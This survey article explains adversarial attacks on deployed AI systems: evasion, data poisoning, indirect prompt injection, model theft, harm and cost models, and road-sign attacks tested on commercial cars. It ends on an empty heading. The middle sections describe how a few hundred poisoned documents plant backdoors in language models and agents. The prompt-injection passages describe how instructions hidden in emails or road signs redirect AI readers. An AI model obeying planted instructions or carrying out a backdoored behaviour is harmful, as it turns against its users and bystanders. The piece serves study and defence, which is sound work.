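# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems and the harm they do

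## What an attack on a deployed AI system is, and whom it can harm

An adversarial attack is an input, or a piece of training data, that someone designs to make an AI system produce a wrong or unwanted result. Examples include a spammer misspelling a word to get past a mail filter and a fraudster wearing a mask in front of a face-recognition camera. A deployed system is a model in real use and everything around it, including the sensors that supply its input, the rules for acting on its output, the account checks, and the staff who review doubtful cases. Adversarial attacks exploit the way a model learns from data, unlike ordinary hacking such as stealing a password, though a real attacker may well do both.

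The study of such attacks goes back at least to early work by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that spammers could alter messages to get them past simple filters. Attacks on training data followed, against software that learned to recognise computer worms (2006) and spam (2008), according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The field grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to search for the most damaging change to an input. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image-recognition networks misread every picture they tried, using changes that people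 could hardly see, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for them and a quick one-step method for making them. Other researchers carried out attacks with physical objects, using printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and stickers to fool road-sign classifiers. More recently developers have turned language models into AI agents, which browse the web and run commands for their users, and an attack on an agent can consist of ordinary sentences.

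### How small changes add up

Write a picture as a list of numbers x, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). An adversarial example is a second list x′ that the model misreads, although every number in it lies close to its counterpart in x:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i

The limit e is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which few people would notice. The definition assumes that the model classified x correctly and that a person still sees the same thing in x′, since otherwise the new answer would not be a mistake.

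Why should changes that small matter? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest possible model, a linear score. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who wants a higher score raises every input that has a positive weight by e and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e. Each of these moves pushes the score up, so none of them cancels another, and the total shift is

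e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m

where m is the mean absolute weight. The budget e stays the same however large the picture is, while n grows with it.

Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With three values per pixel it has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.001 and the budget is 8/255. The shift is then 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, although the average input contributed only about 0.00003 of it. If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of −2 means 12 percent and a score of +2.7 means 94 percent, so the attacker has turned a fairly confident "no" into a confident "yes". (The true figure would be slightly lower, because a value already at 0 or 1 can move only one way.)

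Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because about half of the random moves push it up and half push it down. If every weight has the size 0.001, noise that moves each input by e in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.012, nearly four hundred times less than the attacker's changes do. Szegedy and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits. About half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while calculated changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

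Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary digits and 99 percent of altered ones. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. That is not a small change, but they considered it justified because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. A much smaller change was enough for a photograph. Changing each pixel by no more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file records, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

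The linear account may not explain what happens in deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its central assumption, that a deep network behaves almost linearly near a given picture. The adversarial picture lay many linear pieces away from the original, so the assumption fails. The sum above is therefore a proof for linear models and only an intuition for deep ones, though nobody disputes that the attack works on both.

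### Four types of attack

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) count eleven types of attack, sorted by technique, in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They object, with some reason, that the American taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and so lists the same attack several times. Most attacks on deployed systems use one of four techniques.

*Evasion* means altering an input at the time of use so that the system misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me, a face-recognition service. Several US states relied on ID.me to check claims for unemployment benefit. The alleged method involved no calculation and no budget e limiting the size of the change, so evasion covers much more than the barely visible changes of the 2013 experiments.

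*Data poisoning* means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. For example, a spammer can make a spam filter block genuine invoices by getting messages full of everyday business words into its training examples of spam. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a particular pattern, and the model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input.

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions for an AI system in a web page, email or file that it will read. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. An assistant summarising a mailbox may therefore follow an instruction in an email to forward the other messages to a stranger. The mailbox's owner did not type that instruction, whereas in a jailbreak the user types the text that gets a model to drop its restrictions.

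In *model or data theft*, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy of it or to find out what was in its training data. For example, someone who queries a model trained on an addiction clinic's records might work out that a neighbour's record was among them, and so learn that the neighbour was a patient.

Attackers can also combine these techniques. *SoK* (2026) describes how planted training data can make a model easier to fool later, and how one attack on a running model can give the attacker what they need for the next. An attacker who steals a copy of the model, for instance, can practise evasion attacks on it. A company that tests for each attack separately may therefore underestimate the damage.

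### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate the best change directly, as in the linear example. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, sometimes with a confidence score and sometimes without one. With enough queries, this attacker can still make progress by changing the input a little, checking whether the output changes, and keeping the changes that help. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily make a thousand queries when they are free and anonymous, but has little hope of doing so against a service that locks an account after twenty suspicious attempts.

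Researchers often assume a white-box attacker because they want to know the worst case. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because their owners keep the model's parameters secret. That reasoning does not apply to models whose makers publish the parameters.

Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to, because of transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an attack on a model he holds and then uses it on one he cannot inspect. This can work because networks trained for the same task share some of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits until one small network misread all of them, then showed the same digits to a second network, which misread 20 percent. Larger random noise caused the second network no errors. The first network misread only 7 percent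 of the digits altered to fool the second, so attacks can transfer, but not reliably. Researchers have also used this approach on a commercial product. They trained a "shadow" model to imitate the email protection of the security company Proofpoint, studied the imitation, and used what they learned to get past the original.

### Fooling a model and defeating a system

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. The meaning of that rate depends largely on whether the goal was to fool a model or to get something out of the system around it.

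Access is the most obvious difference. In a laboratory, the attacker edits the numbers that go into the model. Sun, Tan and Zhou (2018), in *A survey of practical adversarial example attacks*, point out that someone facing a door camera can change only what is in front of the lens. He must use colours that a printer can produce, and his patterns must be fairly smooth because he cannot control single pixels from a distance. Before the image reaches the face-recognition model, a separate "liveness" check may test whether it shows a living person or a printed photograph.

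Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, were better placed than most to study such attacks, since they attacked deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to the systems' internals. Even so, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter. Physical objects that fooled a vision model in one frame of video often failed in the next. Each failed attempt takes effort and gives the operator a chance to notice the attack.

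*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include a Meta employee, describes four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The first detects automated behaviour, which stops most schemes that depend on rapid repeated queries. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third detects activity unlike that of normal users, such as unusually fast posting. The last, which most research papers attack, is a classifier that judges the content itself. A blocked spammer generally cannot tell which layer caught him. If an altered image beats the classifier 90 percent of the time but only 10 percent of attempts get through the earlier layers, the attack beats the whole system 9 percent of the time.

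An attacker can also defeat a system whose model makes no mistake. Most image systems shrink a picture before passing it to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack in which the shrinking step turns one picture into another, which the model then labels correctly. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often lay in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not remove them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that developers now build models into tools that do not look like AI from the outside, and urges researchers to start from a real system and a specific harm.

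### Kinds of harm, and who bears them

Engineers tend to describe the damage from an attack by its effect on the system. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks, sorts the impacts into wrong outputs, lost privacy and drained resources. Engineers can work from that list, but it leaves out who gets hurt. The category of wrong outputs, for example, includes both a misfiled holiday photograph and a car that fails to stop.

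There is no standard list of harms to people. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) criticizes this gap and proposes more than 66 types of harm, from bodily injury to damage in space. A much shorter scheme, with six kinds of harm and three classes of victim, is enough for attacks on deployed systems. The operator runs the system, the user relies on it, and the bystander does neither and may not know it exists. The entries below are illustrations, not reported cases.

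| Kind of harm | Operator | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | A warehouse worker whom a misdirected robot hits | A passenger in a car that misreads a sign | A pedestrian in front of that car |
| Financial | An agency that pays a false claim | A shopper whose agent buys from a fraudster | A person in whose name the fraudster borrows |
| Privacy | A company that loses trade secrets | A person whose assistant forwards private mail | A patient whose record was in the training data |
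| Reputation | A firm whose chatbot abuses customers | A person whose hijacked assistant sends insults | A person about whom a chatbot repeats a planted lie |
| False belief | Managers who trust a manipulated forecast | A reader who receives a planted answer | Friends to whom the reader passes it on |
| Loss of service | A provider with a clogged system and a large computing bill | Customers who cannot get an answer | A sender whose genuine mail never arrives |

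One attack can fall into several categories at once, and the attacker is often a user. Severity has to be considered separately, and Khan and Prithula stress how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a leaked medical record can't be made private again, whereas a bank can refund stolen money.

Official statistics will not match this scheme neatly. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, groups harms under four headings: health, critical infrastructure, rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A company's loss of money or reputation falls under property. Misinformation falls under rights, along with damage to a private person's reputation, so the totals for these headings will not show how often attacks cause false beliefs.

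The most important distinction for the evidence is between demonstrated harm, which a test has shown to be possible, and realised harm, which befell someone. Under the OECD's similar definitions, an "incident" has led to harm, while a "hazard" could plausibly lead to it, and near misses count as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead uses "incident" for any event that caused harm or could have done so. Two databases covering the same year could therefore report very different numbers of "incidents" without either being wrong.

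ID.me says it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. This is good evidence that people try, but it doesn't measure harm, because a failed attempt takes no money from the benefit fund. If prosecutors are right, the man with the wigs is a better example of actual harm, since they tied his fake licences to a $2.5 million fraud. The Proofpoint work was a demonstration by researchers and did not lead to attacks by criminals.

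Some of the harm that AI systems do involves no attacker. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) distinguishes users who deliberately get round a safeguard from ordinary users who trigger the same failure by accident. The harmful output may be identical, but only the deliberate case should be counted as an attack. A complaint or news story does not always include enough detail to tell which case it describes.

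### Reckless use

Reckless use means using an attack without weighing the harm to others, whether or not the attacker intends harm. In criminal law, recklessness usually requires that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway, but here the term also covers someone who never considered the risk.

Profit is the most familiar motive. A seller who hides instructions for shopping agents on a product page wants sales and doesn't consider the buyer who ends up with the worse product. A prankster may put stickers on a stop sign to see whether cars misread it. Someone angry at a company for collecting pictures without permission may poison its data in protest, altering pictures so that its models learn the wrong thing.

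Attacks used for self-protection are harder to judge. A person who wears a pattern to avoid face recognition may have good reason to distrust the system, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) treats altered inputs as a way to correct harm that an algorithm does to people. But the same technique can help a thief get past a shop camera or cast suspicion on someone else. Research on live systems can also do harm, because a successful test may affect real customers. *SoK* avoids this risk by not testing real-world systems, so it does not show whether its combined attacks would work on one.

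An attack's danger to other people depends largely on how far its effects spread. The attacker's motive doesn't settle the question, since a well-meant attack can be careless and a selfish one may not endanger others. An applicant who alters a photograph in his own file affects one decision, although a rival may lose a place because of it. A sticker on a public sign reaches every car that passes until someone removes it, and an instruction planted in a web page reaches every agent that reads the page. Poisoned training data can affect all the users of a model, and the person who planted it usually cannot undo it.

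## When an attack pays and when a defence is worth its cost

Attackers and defenders both have limited money, and a rough comparison of cost and expected gain often predicts what they will do. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives a simple model of the attacker's choice. An attacker spends C trying to take something worth V, and the chance of success, q, depends on both the attacker's and the defender's spending. The attack pays if qV is greater than C. A fraudster with a 2 percent chance of getting $10,000 can therefore spend up to $200 on the attempt. Automation can make a previously unprofitable attack worthwhile because the same money buys a higher chance of success.

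The defender's sum is harder, since a defence can cost money even on days when nobody attacks.

### The break-even accuracy of a robust model

A company can train its model to resist altered inputs, usually by including adversarial examples in the training data. Such a "robust" model tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because it ignores weak patterns that help prediction but that an attacker can exploit. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when this trade is worth making, and conclude that for most companies it isn't. Their model has five quantities:

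- A, the accuracy of the normal model
- p, the share of all inputs that are attacks
- z, the accuracy that the company gives up by making the model robust
- cn, the cost of an ordinary error
- ca, the cost of an error that an attacker causes

Every attack on the normal model succeeds. An attack on the robust model succeeds only as often as that model errs anyway, which is 1 − A + z of the time. The expected loss per input is then

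normal model: cn(1 − p)(1 − A) + ca·p

robust model: cn(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ca·p(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling gives

ca·p(A − z) = cn(1 − p)z

The left side is what the company saves by defeating attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra ordinary errors. If k = ca/cn, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

(The simplified equation in the paper lacks a factor z in one term, but the paper's worked example agrees with this formula.)

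If a normal model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same, then k is 1 and z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model must therefore be at least 94.05 percent accurate. Out of 100,000 inputs, the normal model makes 4,950 ordinary errors and gets all 1,000 attacks wrong. At $1 an error it loses $5,950, the same as a robust model with 94.05 percent accuracy. Few robust models come that close to the normal model's accuracy.

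If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the normal model loses $104,950, of which attacks account for $100,000, and the break-even accuracy falls to about 47 percent. When attacks cause nearly all the loss, stopping them is worth almost any number of ordinary mistakes, though this figure is not a recommendation to install a model that is wrong more than half the time. The result depends mainly on the product kp, so a tenth as many attacks, each ten times as costly, would give nearly the same break-even accuracy.

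Raff and colleagues accept that k can be very large. An honest customer who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court may order them to repay it, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Their general advice against robust models therefore depends on attacks being rare, and they have little data on how often attacks happen.

Two assumptions in the equation favour the robust model. One is that every attack on the normal model succeeds. The other is that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs, whereas real robust models usually do worse under attack. In the paper's text, all attacks on a robust model fail, which favours it even more and does not match the equation. The equation also keeps the share p fixed, although real attackers look for weak targets and leave strong ones alone.

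Robust models also cost more to train. Using figures from 2019, Raff and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000, and that a robust one takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose the ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and a robust one with 94.5 percent accuracy costs $100,000. With k = 1 and errors at $1 each, the robust model saves 0.45 cents per decision, so the company must make 22 million decisions to recover the extra $99,000. With k = 100, it needs only about 105,000. A company that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost each time.

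### Which attacks an average company should expect

Raff and colleagues then rate three types of attack, each at three levels of attacker knowledge, for an average company. They chose the values of p, z and the costs by judgment, so the ratings are informed opinions. They rate all white-box attacks "impractical". For example, someone who knows a hospital's systems well enough to alter a scan undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. For attackers with partial or minimal knowledge, the rating depends on the technique.

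One source calls evasion "realistic" because the attacker only has to send inputs and look at the answers. But it also cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the system succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with full knowledge.

Theft is "solvable" without a robust model. A company can use differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to a model's answers so that they reveal very little about any one person's record. Google and the US Census Bureau have both used it. Differential privacy does less to stop someone copying the model itself, but Raff and colleagues doubt that copying pays, because a thief could build a model instead, and one who copies will always be behind the original. That argument weakens as good models become more expensive to build.

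Some researchers call poisoning "unrealistic" and put its probability, p, close to zero. They argue that tests have often found it ineffective, and that a company can check who labels its data, attach a cryptographic signature to each labelled example so that later tampering shows, and restore an earlier copy if needed. They add that an attacker who must change a lot of data has better uses for his time. This argument is convincing for a company that collects and labels its own examples, but much less so for a language model, which learns from web text that almost anyone can write. A signature can show that a page hasn't been changed since it was collected, but not whether it was already poisoned.

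### How much poisoned text a language model needs

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If that were true, large models would be fairly safe, because the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

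One hundred poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Poisoning 0.1 percent of that text would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

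However, gibberish is a low-stakes result, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also argues in its account of the study that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is. They simulated planted comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and put the pages through the cleaning steps of an open training dataset. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering:

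0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the data. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments, which a spammer could do, though moderators might delete some.

The two studies' results are hard to combine, however, because the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words of natural English, while the 250 documents were much longer and contained long stretches of gibberish. Graf and colleagues also found that having a model rewrite the training text removes this kind of gibberish, but about two thirds of planted factual claims survive. Later training weakened the planted claims too. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison making up 0.1 percent of the text raised the preference for one company over its rival by 19 percentage points, which fell to 2.6 points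 after training on clean instructions.

More harmful backdoors seem to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small AI agents on poisoned web text, then trained them further on clean data. In the more effective of two versions, poisoning 0.1 percent of the text, or about 500,000 documents, led the largest agent to issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts. In the less effective version, the success rate fell from 20 percent at the same share to 1.4 percent with 2,500 poisoned documents, though the lower figure comes from a single training run. Later training on clean data therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, but neither experiment shows that 250 documents can make an agent act against its user.

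An attacker may instead want to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted various shares of the training text and found that the general loss of quality followed a power law in the share. A fixed number of bad documents therefore does less damage as the dataset grows, because it makes up a smaller share of the text.

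People are trying to poison training data anyway. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Poison Fountain, a public service that supplies web crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors. A manual check of a sample found defects in 66.5 percent of the code documents. Yet 93.6 percent of the service's code passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. The study also found that Common Crawl had stored 564 documents from three web addresses serving poisoned text or endless generated pages meant to trap crawlers. That is far too few to lower a large model's general quality, and the study doesn't trace harm to any finished model.

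Calling poisoning "unrealistic" is still too strong for models trained on the open web. People do attempt it and some of the material gets through, so p is small but not zero, and it multiplies a cost that Raff and colleagues themselves rate as large. Their equation is also of limited use here because they built it for evasion, whereas the natural defences against poisoning are to screen the training text and to check an agent's actions before they take effect.

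### The losses that the operator does not count

A more basic objection, which applies to every kind of attack, is that the model counts only the operator's own costs, cn and ca, and leaves out harm to anyone else. If a successful attack also costs outsiders h, the ratio for the operator and outsiders together is (ca + h)/cn, which may be far larger than the operator's k.

Suppose that any error costs the operator $1, and each successful attack costs outsiders another $99. The company can keep its 95 percent accurate model or switch to a robust one with 90 percent accuracy. Per 100,000 inputs, 1 percent of them attacks, the losses are:

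| | Normal model, 95% accurate | Robust model, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's loss | $5,950 | $10,000 |
| Outsiders' loss from attacks | $99,000 | $9,900 |
| Total | $104,950 | $19,900 |

A company that looks only at its own line keeps the normal model. It saves $4,050, and other people lose $89,100.

Ordinary errors can hurt outsiders too, so counting harm to outsiders does not always strengthen the case for the robust model. A stricter mail filter, for instance, blocks more genuine messages. The robust model in the table makes 4,950 more ordinary errors, and if each one cost outsiders more than about $17, switching to it would do more harm than good overall.

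Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality, and compare insecure computers to polluting factories. An operator can overlook this harm without being callous, because it may never hear from a person in whose name a fraudster borrowed, and that person may not know which company's identity check failed. Attackers can also leave harm to others out of their decisions. A thief who gains $500 and causes $50,000 of damage compares the $500 with his expenses, and considers the damage only if he cares about it or expects someone to make him pay. Fines and compensation can give both operators and attackers a reason to take the harm into account, provided that someone can trace it to its source.

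Raff and colleagues would probably reply that even a very large h does not justify a robust model if something cheaper protects outsiders just as well. An operator can require a credit card or security key before anyone uses the system, add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that attacks go out of date. Staff can also check a random sample of decisions to estimate how high p could be.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) supports this view for evasion. It examines a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a monitoring model. Even the version that gives the attacker only partial knowledge assumes the employee can see 30 percent of a week's accesses, or nearly 25,000, while a doctor working all seven days would see about 140 patients. The attacker would also have to gain access to the monitoring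 model and send it many unusual queries, which ordinary security staff could notice.

This reply is right about which defence to buy, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. A company that ignores h, the harm to outsiders, will also spend too little on credit-card checks and audits. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. When the loss from a breach per unit of AI use, S, is greater than 1, the spending that minimises the firm's total cost leaves a breach probability of 1/√S. With S = 4, the firm accepts a 50 percent chance of a breach. If outsiders lose three times as much as the firm, the full loss is 16 and the right probability is 25 percent, so a firm that counts only its own losses runs twice the risk it should.

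Raff and colleagues recommend robust versions of the riskiest models for governments and their suppliers, banks and other lucrative targets, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They add firms that have already had data stolen and makers of software that attackers can take apart on their own computers, based on their review of real cases. They also expect more companies to need robust models eventually, as better ordinary security leaves the model as the easiest way in.

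Most entries on this list are there because an attack would reward the attacker. Hospitals are not on it because criminals currently make more from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, than from adversarial attacks. This reasoning is a reasonable way to forecast attacks made for money, but it doesn't work well for a prankster with stickers at a road junction, who expects no payment and may still cause a crash.

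## Road-sign attacks tested on commercial cars

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and an image model, then show the driver the result or act on it. If a sticker can make such a car miss a stop sign, anyone with a colour printer can endanger strangers. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, first on their own models and later on commercial cars.

### From research models to Tesla cars

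The best-known experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the target model misread it in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The model was a research classifier and the vehicle only carried the camera, so the experiment did not test how a real car handles signs.

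*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported nearly the opposite. The researchers attached printed stop signs, some of them altered, to a real one and drove towards it several times. Their detector rarely misread the altered signs, because the distance and angle kept changing and the camera was seldom close enough to pick up the pattern before the sign left its view. But the detector was also slow to detect the unaltered print, so the use of paper signs may partly explain the result.

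*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested adversarial traffic signs on a production car, and two tests reported in 2020 involved Teslas. In one, covered by Fortune (2020), the security company McAfee put electrical tape on a speed-limit sign and fooled a Tesla's camera system, which Mobileye supplied. In the other, researchers inserted a few frames of a road sign into the video on a billboard. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), showing the sign for 0.42 seconds was enough to fool Tesla's system, and 0.125 seconds was enough for one from Mobileye. The systems reported a wrong speed limit or stopped the car.

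*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested an attack on steering rather than sign reading. In more than 95 percent of tests on recorded drives, a patch that looked like dirt on the road misled a production lane-centring system faster than an average driver could react. Further experiments, in simulation and with a real vehicle, ended in a collision every time.

Some commercial systems were clearly vulnerable, but each of these projects covered only one or two, and nobody could say how typical those were.

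### Thirty combinations on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested other researchers' published attacks on four car models from best-selling brands. They presented the work in early 2025 at NDSS, a leading security conference. Some of the attacks hide a real sign from the car, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there. One came from a 2022 University of Maryland project that simulated a car's camera to make patterns that still work as the sign's apparent size and angle change.

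Wang and colleagues relied on transfer attacks built on public models. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove at about 5 mph on a rooftop, which avoided putting other road users at risk without their consent.

The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of attack, car and type of sign. That is a success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of one car, labelled C2. Six attacks targeted that function, and the two that succeeded each worked in all three runs.

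Three successes in three runs do not show that an attack works 100 percent of the time, since one that works 37 percent of the time would do as well about once in twenty tries. The overall figure of 6.67 percent averages one function that a third of the attacks defeated with others that resisted every attack, so it does not describe any of the cars. It understates the risk to owners of C2, especially if an attacker can find out which model is vulnerable and target it.

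In its publicity, UC Irvine (2025) said that stickers on signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles", with possibly hazardous results. This overstates the evidence, which was two successes in thirty on consumer cars that still have a driver.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a design they call spatial memorization, in which the car remembers a sign it has detected even if the camera then loses sight of it. This is sensible, since a lorry may block the view just before a junction. But it means that an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker with a fake sign needs to succeed only once.

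Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If a hiding attack works with probability p at each of them, and a fake sign with probability q, then

chance that the real sign stays hidden = pⁿ

chance that the car accepts the fake = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Take a very good hiding attack, with p = 95 percent, and a poor fake, with q = 10 percent:

| Chances to detect the sign | Real sign stays hidden | Car accepts the fake |
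|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 19% |
| 5 | 77% | 41% |
| 20 | 36% | 88% |

Over 20 chances, the fake sign with the low success rate is much more likely to work than the hiding attack with the high one. At the 84.8 percent success rate reported in 2017, a stop sign would stay hidden through all 20 chances less than 4 percent of the time.

The formulas assume that the moments are independent, but successive frames look much alike, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If the attack succeeded or failed at all 20 moments together, the chances would stay at 95 and 10 percent, as in the first row. Real attacks fall between full independence and this case. A car may also require several detections in a row before it accepts a sign, which would make a sign harder to fake.

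Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and it is consistent with the billboard test, where a fraction of a second was enough. Lead author Ningfei Wang said in UC Irvine's release that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. The only vulnerable car, C2, had memory, as did two of the cars that resisted the attacks. The fourth car, C1, resisted them without it.

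Poor transfer between models is probably at least as important. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for an older fake-sign attack by pasting the pattern into 1,000 digital scenes. The attack fooled the model it was built on 98.6 percent of the time, but it averaged about 5 percent against seven other models, even with no car or memory involved.

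### A fake sign built to transfer

Ma and colleagues built an attack designed to transfer, and it did much better on real cars, as would be expected if poor transfer was the main obstacle. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a model classifies as a road sign. Then they drove production cars from two leading brands past the printed pictures, ten times in each set-up, while a passenger in the back watched the dashboard and central display. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success could not affect the next pass. In 97 percent of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist.

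The two results don't contradict each other, because the later study tested different cars and signs, used a stronger attack, and didn't try to hide signs. The later result suggests that the earlier figure of 6.67 percent reflected the attacks available at the time and was a poor guide to how safe the cars were. Two of the researchers worked on both projects, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the work.

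A "success" here meant that the sign appeared on a screen. Ma and colleagues tested in a simulator whether a fake stop sign would make a car stop. Their attack stopped the car in all ten runs, and the older attacks never did. The car needs to detect a fake sign only once, but early enough to affect its decision. It detected the older attack they examined most closely only from about 15 metres, which was too late, and the new one from 30.

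Most other recent work has not been tested on production vehicles. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) changes how signs look in near-infrared light, which is invisible to people, but its experiments use openly available models and no manufacturer's system. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on the back of his vehicle. The screen shows patterns that alter the car's steering, and a camera records how the car responds, which lets the attacker lead it turn by turn to a place he chooses. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the physical test used a small model car.

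Some newer driving systems use models that handle both images and language, so an attacker can target them with words on a sign. *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (Schneier, 2026) relays the abstract of a study called CHAI, which uses a form of indirect prompt injection that places misleading written instructions in the camera's view. The Decoder reports that a driving system ignored pedestrians in 81.8 percent of cases. The researchers also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle, but not on a production car. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail) adds that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

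### What the tests on four cars leave open

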